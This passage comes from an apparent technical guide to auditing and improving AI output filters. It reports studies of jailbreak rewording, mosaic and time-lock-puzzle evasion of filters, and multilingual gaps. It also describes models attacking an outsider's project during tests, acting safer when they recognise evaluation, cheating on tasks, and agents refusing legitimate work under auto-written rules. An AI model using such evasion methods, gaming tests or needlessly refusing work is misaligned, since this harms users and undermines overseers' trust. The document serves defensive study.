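| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, such as history, ethnicity or health | Monthly |

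The minimums per risk add up to only 2,500 keywords, so a provider can choose which risks the other 7,500 cover, and none of those has to concern copyright, privacy or physical harm.

A keyword library this large is better suited to routing answers than to blocking them. If each keyword wrongly matched one answer in a million, 10,000 keywords would flag about 10,000 of the assistant's million daily answers. Weekly updates also leave no time for a two-week silent test of each new keyword, so staff would have to test new keywords on stored answers first.

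For most services, the main text of the standard requires providers to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. It requires them to check generated content, using keyword libraries or similar technology, only for models that run on the user's own device. It also requires providers to set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. If a provider counts raw keyword matches, a user could lose access for asking several legitimate questions about a sensitive subject.

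The 500 questions that a model must not refuse are the best part of the design. They cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without them, a provider could easily pass the refusal test by refusing everything on these subjects. A developer elsewhere could write similar questions on subjects that its own filter tends to block.

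#### Pass marks and what is binding

To test generated content, people check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A second check, using keywords or classifiers, also covers at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample that it should answer.

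The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, because that is how the standard defines model-generated content. A provider therefore can't reach it by adding an output filter. But no pass mark applies to the filter itself or to the answers users finally receive. Answers are graded partly by keyword, so a safe answer may fail because it quotes a listed word, and a harmful one may pass because it uses ordinary words. The human check should catch many of these errors.

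An overall mark can hide complete failure on particular risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, ten of the risks outside core values and discrimination, such as privacy, defamation and harm to health, could have 20 questions each. A model that failed all 200 of those questions and passed the rest would score 90 per cent. The appendix sets no separate pass mark for each risk, and a developer who borrows the method should add one.

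The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, whereas the numbers of China's mandatory standards begin with GB alone. It still matters in practice because it supports the filing and registration of AI services, and a provider that ignores it may have trouble with regulators. The 90 per cent mark is the only one the main text requires. The main text also requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others, but it gives no percentages for either. The 95 and 5 per cent marks, the 10,000 keywords and the sizes of the question banks appear only in the appendix, which is "for reference".

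Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the document by the Standardization Administration of China. The center finds it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

#### How question banks differ from red teaming

When a model refuses a harmful question from a question bank, it passes that question and gets the next one. A red teamer would instead reword the request, split it into steps or try again in another language. A high score therefore shows only that the model handles those questions when each is asked once.

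The sample for each risk is also small. A random 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten on a risk with the minimum of 20 questions. If the model passes all ten, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

The standard comes closest to red teaming when its main text suggests a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". Finding such questions requires someone to attack the model. The provider then uses them to improve the model and tests again after each change. The question bank resembles a regression set, but the standard doesn't specify who should look for new failures, how long they should spend or whether they should attack the complete service.

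It also doesn't require the provider to keep these questions out of the bank used for the 90 per cent test. If the same questions appear in both, a rising score may only mean that the model has learned them. Monthly updates reduce this problem if the new questions differ in substance from the old ones. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the test bank to a separate team and letting the engineers see only the scores and a few sample failures.

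## What rules and audits miss

A rule filter does well on any test whose wording resembles its rules, but it may do worse when people ask for the same thing in other words.

### Switching defences on one at a time

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, sent 17 fixed attack prompts to four small simulated services, which ran no language model and mostly echoed what they received. One service had no defences. Another had only a phrase filter, whose eight patterns read the prompt, not the answer, and looked for wording from well-known jailbreaks. A third had only budget controls: a cap on the length of answers, a list of permitted models, and a limit of five requests a second. The last had all of these, required a login to see its tools, and removed credentials and personal data from the text. A scanner counted how often each service behaved in a vulnerable way:

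| Threat | No defences | Phrase filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of the service's hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of computing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The phrase filter stopped jailbreaks and leaks of hidden instructions but not the other threats, and only the full set of defences protected the tools.

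The results for budget controls are misleading. These controls don't read the wording of a request, so they can't recognise a jailbreak. The scanner sent prompts so quickly that their limit of five requests a second cut off many attacks before they finished, which explains the zeros for jailbreaks, hidden instructions and sensitive data. When Maiorano slowed the requests in a second test, the budget controls blocked none of them.

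The phrase filter's zero for jailbreaks is also fragile, because it came from only six prompts, five of which used a trick that one of the filter's patterns was designed to detect. In a larger set of 60 prompts, the filter blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreaks (20 per cent) and 2 of 8 attempts to extract hidden instructions (25 per cent). After a language model reworded each prompt five times, the filter blocked 5 of the 100 reworded jailbreaks (5 per cent) and none of the 40 reworded extraction attempts.

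These samples are small. The two starting rates are based on four and two blocked prompts, and the 95 per cent range for the first is 8 to 42 per cent. Rewordings of the same prompt are also too similar to count as independent trials. The direction of the change is expected, because Maiorano told the rewording model to avoid the original trigger words. Someone trying to evade a filter would do the same, so the test is fair for deliberate evasion. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users happen to phrase a harmful request in words the patterns don't cover.

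Maiorano also tested the full set of defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got exactly the same blocking rates. Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable to the filter. But the grader counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the filter's own phrase, "cannot help with that", so if Gemini refused in other words, the grader recorded a successful attack. The result may simply reflect refusals that the grader missed, as a phrase-matching grader did in Maiorano's other study.

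These falls don't apply directly to output filters. However a user words a request for someone's card number, the answer contains the same sixteen digits, so rules for fixed strings and formats should work better on answers than on prompts. Word lists aimed at harmful meanings don't have this advantage. Even rules that block passages from known texts can miss near-copies, including when no one is trying to evade the filter.

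### The same words in a lesson and a threat

The sentence "I know where you live, and I know when your children leave school" is a useful example in a lesson on recognising stalkers, but a threat in a message that a user wants to send to a former partner. Depending on whether a rule matches the sentence, it will either block both answers or let both through.

Checking the prompt along with the answer helps if the prompt mentions the message's purpose. But users can describe a former partner in endless ways, so the developer has to list phrases for the prompt as well. The user can also lie and say the message is for a novel. A classifier can take more of the conversation into account, but it cannot check that claim either.

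Exceptions that developers write to account for context can also let harmful answers through. In a joint test by several governments' AI safety institutes, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. A filter that exempts answers containing a warning, to avoid blocking good refusals, would not block those answers.

### Gaps between languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test involving institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The testers gave prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and human annotators judged the answers. The test included no rule-based filter, so the results describe the models' own safeguards.

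Across the languages, the annotators found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of it. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 per cent below the best other language for one model and about 14 per cent below for the other.

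Both models are old, and most results come from a single run with few annotators per language, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. If the model refuses less often in Kiswahili, more harmful Kiswahili answers reach the output filter, and the developer's word list for Kiswahili is probably shorter than the one for English.

The models also mixed languages in their answers to prompts in every language except English and French. A filter that chooses its word list by the language of the prompt would miss a harmful sentence in another language. Running every list on every answer would fix this but cause false positives, such as the English entry "die" matching the German article. Identifying the language of each sentence is safer, but difficult for closely related languages. Cantonese is hard because it has no standard spelling, people write it in either traditional or simplified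 characters, and the models tended to confuse it with Mandarin. A Cantonese list needs both sets of characters.

Translation doesn't account for legal differences between countries. One test prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In the UK it lasts until the end of 2035. A filter that compares answers with protected texts must therefore take into account which country's law applies to the user.

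The reliability of automated graders also varied by language. Vij and colleagues used a language model as a grader, and its judgements differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15 per cent of Telugu ones, and more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. A grader that searches for translated English refusal phrases would miss many polite refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, because the models tended to avoid a direct "no" in those languages, where it would be impolite.

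### Harm spread over several answers

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is made of parts that each have ordinary uses, such as the file encryption also found in backup software. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe how a user could request such parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. They call this a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one answer at a time will find nothing wrong, because no single answer breaks the harm policy.

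Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. Someone who knows this needs less help from the assistant. The risk is greater when that plan is easy to find but the parts take skill to make, or when the model will also supply the plan.

The paper gives the extreme example of a filter that permits only two answers. If the model cooperates, one answer can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the user can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. No check on individual answers can prevent this, but a limit on requests can make it very slow. The 8,000 requests take about 27 minutes at five a second and 80 days at 100 a day.

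### Can any filter judge meaning?

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that some of these failures are unavoidable with any filter. The harm from an answer that contains a program depends on what the program does when run. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can sort all programs correctly into harmful and harmless.

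The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and answers, which are finite. It also concerns methods that must be right about every program. Virus scanners are subject to the same limit but still catch a great deal of malware. A filter can block any program it can't analyse, although this produces more false positives.

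Their other argument covers answers of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, that the filter checks only the result, and that the filter must block an encoded harmful text if the user might be able to decode it. Some code turns a forbidden text into exactly the text of a harmless answer, such as a soup recipe. The user might have that code, so the filter must block the recipe. The same applies to every other answer, so the filter has to block everything or permit everything.

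The argument holds only if the filter must block anything that *might* be harmful. A filter that blocks only what is probably harmful would let the soup recipe through and would almost always be right. The user also rarely knows the forbidden text in advance, which they would need in order to choose a code that turns it into a recipe. Simple codes usually produce strings that look like nonsense, which a rule can flag. The strict result doesn't cover a filter that also reads the prompt, which may contain the instructions for the code.

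The theory also doesn't rule out plain string matching. A program can always determine whether an answer contains a listed string, so a developer can guarantee that no delivered answer contains a particular password, though not that no answer reveals it in another form. A service that sends only answers approved in advance could offer a stronger guarantee, but that would suit a parking-ticket assistant better than a homework helper. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, for example by restricting which tools and data a model can use when it reads text from an untrusted source.

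#### Hiding a request in a puzzle

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters with limited computing time. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 squares 2 ten times in a row, keeping only the remainder after each step, and gets 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4. Since 2⁴ is 16, the result is the same with far less work. In a real puzzle n has hundreds of digits, and experts believe that without its factors there is no way to skip the steps or do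 them in parallel.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hide it in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model writes the prompt, choosing each word partly at random. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random, so the prompt reads like any other. A specially built model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

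The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. It also requires a model that looks for hidden requests and obeys them. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but say that attackers have exploited contrived-looking flaws before. In 2016, such a flaw in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum allowed the theft of more than $60 million.

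The paper's result for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The answer itself contains a puzzle, and the puzzle's solution is what makes the answer harmful. The filter can't find the solution in a reasonable time, but the outside world eventually does. A more realistic example in the paper is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. People may not recognise the harm until someone carries out the plan.

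Ball and colleagues also note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Card numbers are easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to drop a rule against them. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but they prove only that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient outside filter is enough. They don't prove that any commercial model is one of those models.

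### Harms outside the plan

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well AI models could hack a permitted target. During one test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the task and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not attacks on outsiders. A filter on the model's final answer would not have helped, because the model acted through tools before it gave that answer.

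Even a demanding standard has gaps like this. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard for safeguards against help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one field, such as chemistry. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

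Timm and colleagues state that passing the standard doesn't prove a model secure, because it leaves out some attack methods and many harms. For example, it excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies, as a patient human attacker's would. The Good–Turing estimate can't fill this gap, because it covers only the kinds of attack the testers were already using.

### Changes after the test

An audit report can become outdated without anyone noticing. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert-guided combinations on the model Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer version had a similar number or more. A company that used the Grok 4.3 results to assess Grok 4.5 would have overestimated the risk in biology and might have underestimated it elsewhere.

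A new model can weaken a filter even if the rules stay the same. If the old model always wrote phone numbers with spaces and the new one uses dots, a pattern that allows only spaces will catch none of the new numbers, and the log will show only that matches have stopped. A new tool can also give the model a way to cause harm that the filter doesn't check for. An audit report should therefore list the changes that would make its results unreliable.

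### Models that recognise a test

After the July incident, the UK institute tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking tasks, each of which gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, tried this in 0.3 per cent and zero per cent of runs respectively.

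The newer models' written reasoning mentioned much more often that the task might be a test of their behaviour. For Mythos 5, this happened in only 2 per cent of runs. The large apparent improvement may mean that the newer models are safer, or that they act more safely when a task looks like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine which.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might have attacked if that had been easier. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of runs. Its reasoning stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results from its tools were fake, so it might behave differently with real ones.

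Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Naming the wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction.

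A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding one line to a task on which the model tended to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but barely changed for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 to 53 per cent). The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results "very tentative".

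Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that in a few months Chinese models went from showing almost no signs of test awareness to nearly matching American models.

A rule filter makes the same decision about the same text whether or not anyone is testing it, but an audit of the whole service can still mislead, because the model may behave differently when requests look like a test. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests and the model writes 50 harmful answers, when the same requests in everyday use would have produced 200. If the filter catches 60 per cent each time, 20 harmful answers get through in the audit and 80 in everyday use. The audit measures the filter's recall correctly but underestimates the harm fourfold. Testers can look for this gap by taking their prompts from real conversations and comparing the results with a sample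 of live traffic.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A test that finds no bad behaviour deserves less confidence if the model's reasoning mentions being tested.

### Tests that the law forbids

Auditors usually find out whether a system can produce something harmful by trying to make it do so. For sexual images of children, that attempt may itself be a crime. In the UK it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. In November 2025 the government said this was preventing developers from testing their models properly. It proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to run these tests.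 The proposal doesn't cover testers without authorisation, even if they mean well.

US federal law prohibits knowingly producing or possessing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. As of 2025 it had no exemption for red teaming. Prosecutors might well decline to charge a company that was testing its safeguards in good faith, but its staff would be depending on that decision.

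These laws mainly concern images, but auditors of text assistants also need legal advice. In England and Wales, for example, it is an offence to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children, and an auditor might be testing whether the assistant would produce such guidance.

Developers can still test parts of the system with harmless substitutes. They can add the hash of a teapot picture to the filter's store of known images and confirm that the filter blocks the picture. They can test the check on prompts with the image generator disconnected, so that no image can be generated. These tests show whether the checks work, but not what the model would produce if they failed. The testers should state in the audit report that they left this untested for legal reasons, since readers might otherwise take an empty row to mean that they found nothing.

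### Careless users and determined attackers

Rule filters can still be useful even though people can get around them, because many harmful answers don't come from someone trying to do so. A model may accidentally repeat a customer's card number, or copy a long passage from a copyrighted book because the user asked for the opening chapter. Someone who asks for something harmful on impulse may give up after the filter blocks their first attempt.

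Suppose that 80 of the assistant's 100 harmful answers a day come from accidents and careless requests, and 20 from people who are prepared to reword theirs. Suppose also that the 60 answers the filter catches in the running example are 56 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. Preventing 56 accidental harms a day is well worth a quarter of a millisecond per answer. But the filter's recall is only 20 per cent against determined users, compared with 60 per cent overall, and those users can try again. The team should report recall for the two groups separately, and leave the filter out of any estimate of how well the service resists a determined attacker.

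Timm and colleagues recommend screening both inputs and outputs as extra layers, and compare this with designing a plane to land safely after one engine fails. The comparison works well for accidents but overstates the protection against an attacker, who can look for a request that gets past every layer. That search can be cheap. The researchers put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak using random combinations at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

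Rules can also stop being worth keeping. If the developer later adds a classifier that catches 54 of the same 56 accidental harms, the rules prevent only two more a day while still blocking up to 1,000 harmless answers. The developer can check this by having the rules record matches for a week without blocking anything, then counting the harmful answers that only the rules caught. The developer can then remove any rules that caught none of these and don't guard against anything catastrophic.

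## How findings feed classifiers, training and monitoring

After an audit, the team should triage the failures, deciding what kind of repair each one needs before making any. A new rule is usually the quickest repair, but it works poorly against a harm with no fixed wording and can't fix a fault in the software around the filter.

### Triage

Triage starts with reproducing the failure. Suppose a tester once got the assistant to reveal a private person's phone number. An engineer sends the same conversation repeatedly to the same versions of the model and filter, and counts how often the assistant reveals the number. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 attempts will produce no failure, so a few clean runs do not justify closing the report.

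The engineer then looks for the cause in the record of what each component did. If the filter never matched the number, the pattern may be too narrow, but if the filter matched it and the user still received it, the fault is elsewhere. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a case of the second kind in *Constitutional Classifiers*, from an audit at Anthropic in which outsiders attacked a model guarded by trained classifiers. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had flagged the text correctly. A software error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so retraining the classifier on that answer would not have fixed the problem.

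A flaw in the grader can also be the cause. In the same audit, the most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, for example by getting the model to write very long answers that earned points through sheer volume. The right response to those reports is to improve the grader and regrade the earlier results.

Teams decide which failures to fix first by how severe and how frequent they are. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day. If one answer in 10,000 contains a stray phone number, that happens 100 times a day. If one in ten million contains usable weapons instructions, that happens only about once every ten days, but the team should still fix the weapons failure first.

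| Finding | Likely remedy | How to check the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A listed string or known format gets through | New rule, or a fix to how the filter converts text | Rerun the failure and a store of harmless answers |
| A harmful meaning appears in many wordings | New training data for the classifier | Attacks from people who didn't supply the data |
| The model complies with a whole class of harmful requests, or refuses harmless ones | Safety training | A separate audit, unlike the training examples |
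| Graders disagree about whether the answer was harmful | Clearer harm policy | Two people regrade the same answers |
| The harm depends on a tool or feature | Restrict or remove the feature | Test the complete product |
| The harm shows only across many answers or accounts | Monitoring | Search past conversations for known cases |
| The filter flagged the text but the user received it | Software repair | Send a harmless test phrase through the service |

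Many failures need both a quick repair and a slower one. A narrow rule can go live the same day while the team collects data for a classifier. The team should review the rule when the classifier is ready. OpenAI used both a longer blocklist and a new classifier for DALL·E 3.

### GOV.UK Chat

Red teaming of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, led to an output check, but not a rule-based one. The tests, run in 2024, exposed problems that the developers didn't believe they could solve by changing the model's instructions. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of its decision, describes three ways they considered to check the finished answer, all using language models.

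The team considered three ways to check answers. A separate model call for each kind of problem would have been transparent and flexible, but slow and expensive. A single call covering every problem would be faster and cheaper, but its long prompt might fail in ways that were harder to trace. The team expected a specially trained model to be more accurate, but it would need a large set of examples. They chose the single call, using GPT-4o, because it had done well in tests and the deadline for a live pilot was close. If an answer failed the check, the user would get a general message that didn't identify the problem.

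The team singled out false positives as a concern and still had to measure them in live use. It accepted that the check would miss some unsuitable answers, because the pilot was closed to the general public. That was reasonable for a small trial, but a public launch would also need a measured miss rate.

### Blocking an attack after one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer can block a type of attack after seeing very few examples of it. The models are now old, but the comparison between rules and a classifier is still useful. All the defences checked the user's prompt, not the model's answer.

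For each of six published jailbreak methods, the researchers gave a language model one observed example and had it write 1,000 attempts at similar attacks with other harmful goals. They then built five defences from these attacks and a collection of harmless prompts. For one defence, a language model wrote regular expressions and repeatedly revised them to match more attacks and fewer harmless prompts. For another, the researchers retrained Llama Guard 2, Meta's guard model, on the same material.

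Given one example of each type of attack, the retrained guard and the regular expressions both cut the success of new attacks of the same type more than 15-fold, averaged over three target models, and the retrained guard cut it more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each attack, which a real attacker might try after being blocked. The retrained guard still reduced success more than 15-fold, but the regular expressions lost much more of their effect.

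The generated attacks also helped the classifier more than the rules. Without them, about 12 per cent of attacks, counting both the original and altered versions, got past the retrained classifier. With 1,000 generated attacks per method, only about 1.3 per cent did. The same generated attacks roughly halved the success rate against the regular expressions. A developer with one good example can therefore write a useful rule in an afternoon, but should also generate variants of the example and save them for the classifier.

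All five defences blocked more harmless prompts than before, and the retrained guard showed the smallest increase. The guard's training included prompts from WildChat, the collection that the researchers also used to measure false positives. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the guard's good result may come from a better fit to that collection.

Fast repair also depends on noticing the attack. It works best if an attacker needs many answers to do serious harm, or tests a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, a rule added afterwards can't prevent it.

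### Rules that models write from failures

Several systems from 2026 automatically write new rules after a failure. Most protect agents (models that act through tools), so they check planned actions rather than answers. Their rules are often sentences that a language model interprets, whereas a rule filter matches patterns.

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe an agent that responds to an incident by repairing what it can and then writing a rule against similar plans. They also had a language model write the rules for detecting incidents. These rules detected 85 to 96 per cent of incidents, depending on the kind of agent, but some followed their examples too closely. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave, for instance, misses other dangerous objects, while a rule saying only that a microwave may cause a fire is so vague that it raises false alarms. The researchers conclude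 that people need to check and correct such rules.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 detailed instructions. Each states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not rewrite the failing test to make it pass, unless correcting the test is part of the task. In 300 runs on 100 new tasks, the instructions reduced the share of runs with misbehaviour from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent. The share that succeeded completely rose from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent.

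However, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3 per cent of runs, which it had never done without the instructions. Every task contained a planted problem, so ordinary work might cause fewer needless refusals. The rate is still high enough that developers should test automatically written rules on harmless work before using them.

In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) automate triage by using a language model to choose, from the record of each failed run, whether to revise a written policy that the agent reads or a rule that blocks its actions. When the researchers used each defence alone, the policy did better than the blocking rules against five of six kinds of attack. For attacks spread over several requests, the policy cut the success rate from 30.9 to 4.8 per cent, while the blocking rules cut it only to 26.5 per cent.

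Using both together gave 12.1 per cent, worse than the policy alone. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules caught superficial patterns, which reduced the pressure on the policy to develop general principles. A team that trains its classifier only on answers that got past the word list could create the same problem. It should also train the classifier on the harmful answers that the rules caught.

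How well repairs work also depends on which model writes them. In a test with false information planted in the agent's memory, repairs written by GPT-5.5 cut attack success from 63.9 to 20.3 per cent. But the agent then completed only 7.2 per cent of its users' tasks during attacks, down from 57.8 per cent with no added defence, a loss that measuring attack success alone would miss.

Network security has a longer history of automatic rule writing, and its problems are similar. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports that many rules written by language models to scan web requests failed to match even the attacks they came from, because they searched for the wrong text. Attacks containing distinctive commands were usually easy to detect, while attempts to bypass a login often had no distinguishing feature. The system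 in *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) replays malware against its draft rules and tries them on harmless traffic. This raised a version of the F1 score to 0.539, from 0.456 when only the syntax was checked. A team can test each automatically written output rule in the same way, on the original harmful answer and on stored harmless ones.

### Turning findings into a better classifier

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They also translated and reworded the examples, and used a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. If an audit reveals a gap, the developer can add a category to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. The permitted categories, which for chemical weapons include the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry,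 are essential for limiting false positives.

An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that checked both prompts and answers. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a usable product. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless content, added more variations of the examples and reset the thresholds. That version blocked more than 95 per cent of a set of new attacks and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But it covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so comparing the two results doesn't give an exact measure of how much the changes helped.

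Sharma and colleagues also reused a sample of the testers' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. The attack success rate was about 16 per cent for a model without safety training and 14 per cent for one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent. Adding an output classifier as well stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, which brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent.

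Later testing found weaknesses that more training examples alone might not have fixed. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others got the model to answer in a disguised form that made sense only alongside the prompt. An output classifier that checks the answer without the prompt is unlikely to detect a good disguise, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a classifier that reads both together.

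Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries with separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the combined classifier, about half the rate. These counts are small, and if the two systems were equally strong, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the redesign worked, though the reason for it is convincing.

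The combined classifier also used 50 per cent more compute. The researchers reduced this by adding a smaller classifier to decide which traffic needs a closer check. In the final version, the smaller classifier examines the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger one. During a month of silent testing on real traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Testers found one serious vulnerability in this version in about 198,000 attempts.

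### Choosing the threshold

A sensible way to choose the threshold score at which a classifier blocks an answer is to

minimise A(t) subject to F(t) ≤ ε

where t is the threshold, A(t) is the attack success rate, F(t) is the false-positive rate, and ε is the highest false-positive rate the team will accept. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers and more harmless ones. For a single classifier, the solution is therefore the lowest threshold that stays within the limit.

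A pipeline with several classifiers may have many combinations of thresholds that stay within the limit on false positives, so the team has to search for the best one. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks. They set separate limits for three kinds of harmless conversation, including a maximum false-positive rate of 5 per cent on single questions from WildChat. Separate limits stop a good result on one kind of conversation from hiding a bad result on another.

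Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, use the same principle for a set of checks on biology questions. They compared three keyword lists on 60 prompts, not answers:

| Keyword list | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Selected by people | 2 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All terms combined | 13 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

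The test is far too small to show which list to use. In its results, the list selected by people is the best choice if the false-positive limit is 10 per cent, and only the short list meets a limit of 5 per cent. But 2 flags in 30 prompts are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent. If the assistant may wrongly block at most 200 answers in a million, then by the rule of three, showing that a threshold meets this limit would take about 15,000 harmless answers without a single flag.

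In Meng and Zhang's system, every successful attack leads to a new rule or a changed threshold and becomes a training example for the model. The false-positive limit is essential because a team that lowered the threshold after each successful attack would otherwise eventually block nearly everything.

### Searching past and future conversations

Some patterns that testers find are too imprecise for blocking but still useful for monitoring. Suppose a phrase occurs in 30 per cent of the harmful answers produced by one kind of attack, and in one harmless answer in 1,000. On a service that gives about a million harmless answers a day, a blocking rule would stop about 1,000 of them. A monitoring program could look for users with at least three matches in a week.

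If matches are independent, a user who receives 50 harmless answers has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching three matches, while one who receives 50 harmful answers through the attack will almost certainly reach three. Real matches are not independent, because a toxicology student, for example, may ask about the same subject all week. A person should therefore read the conversations before the service suspends anyone.

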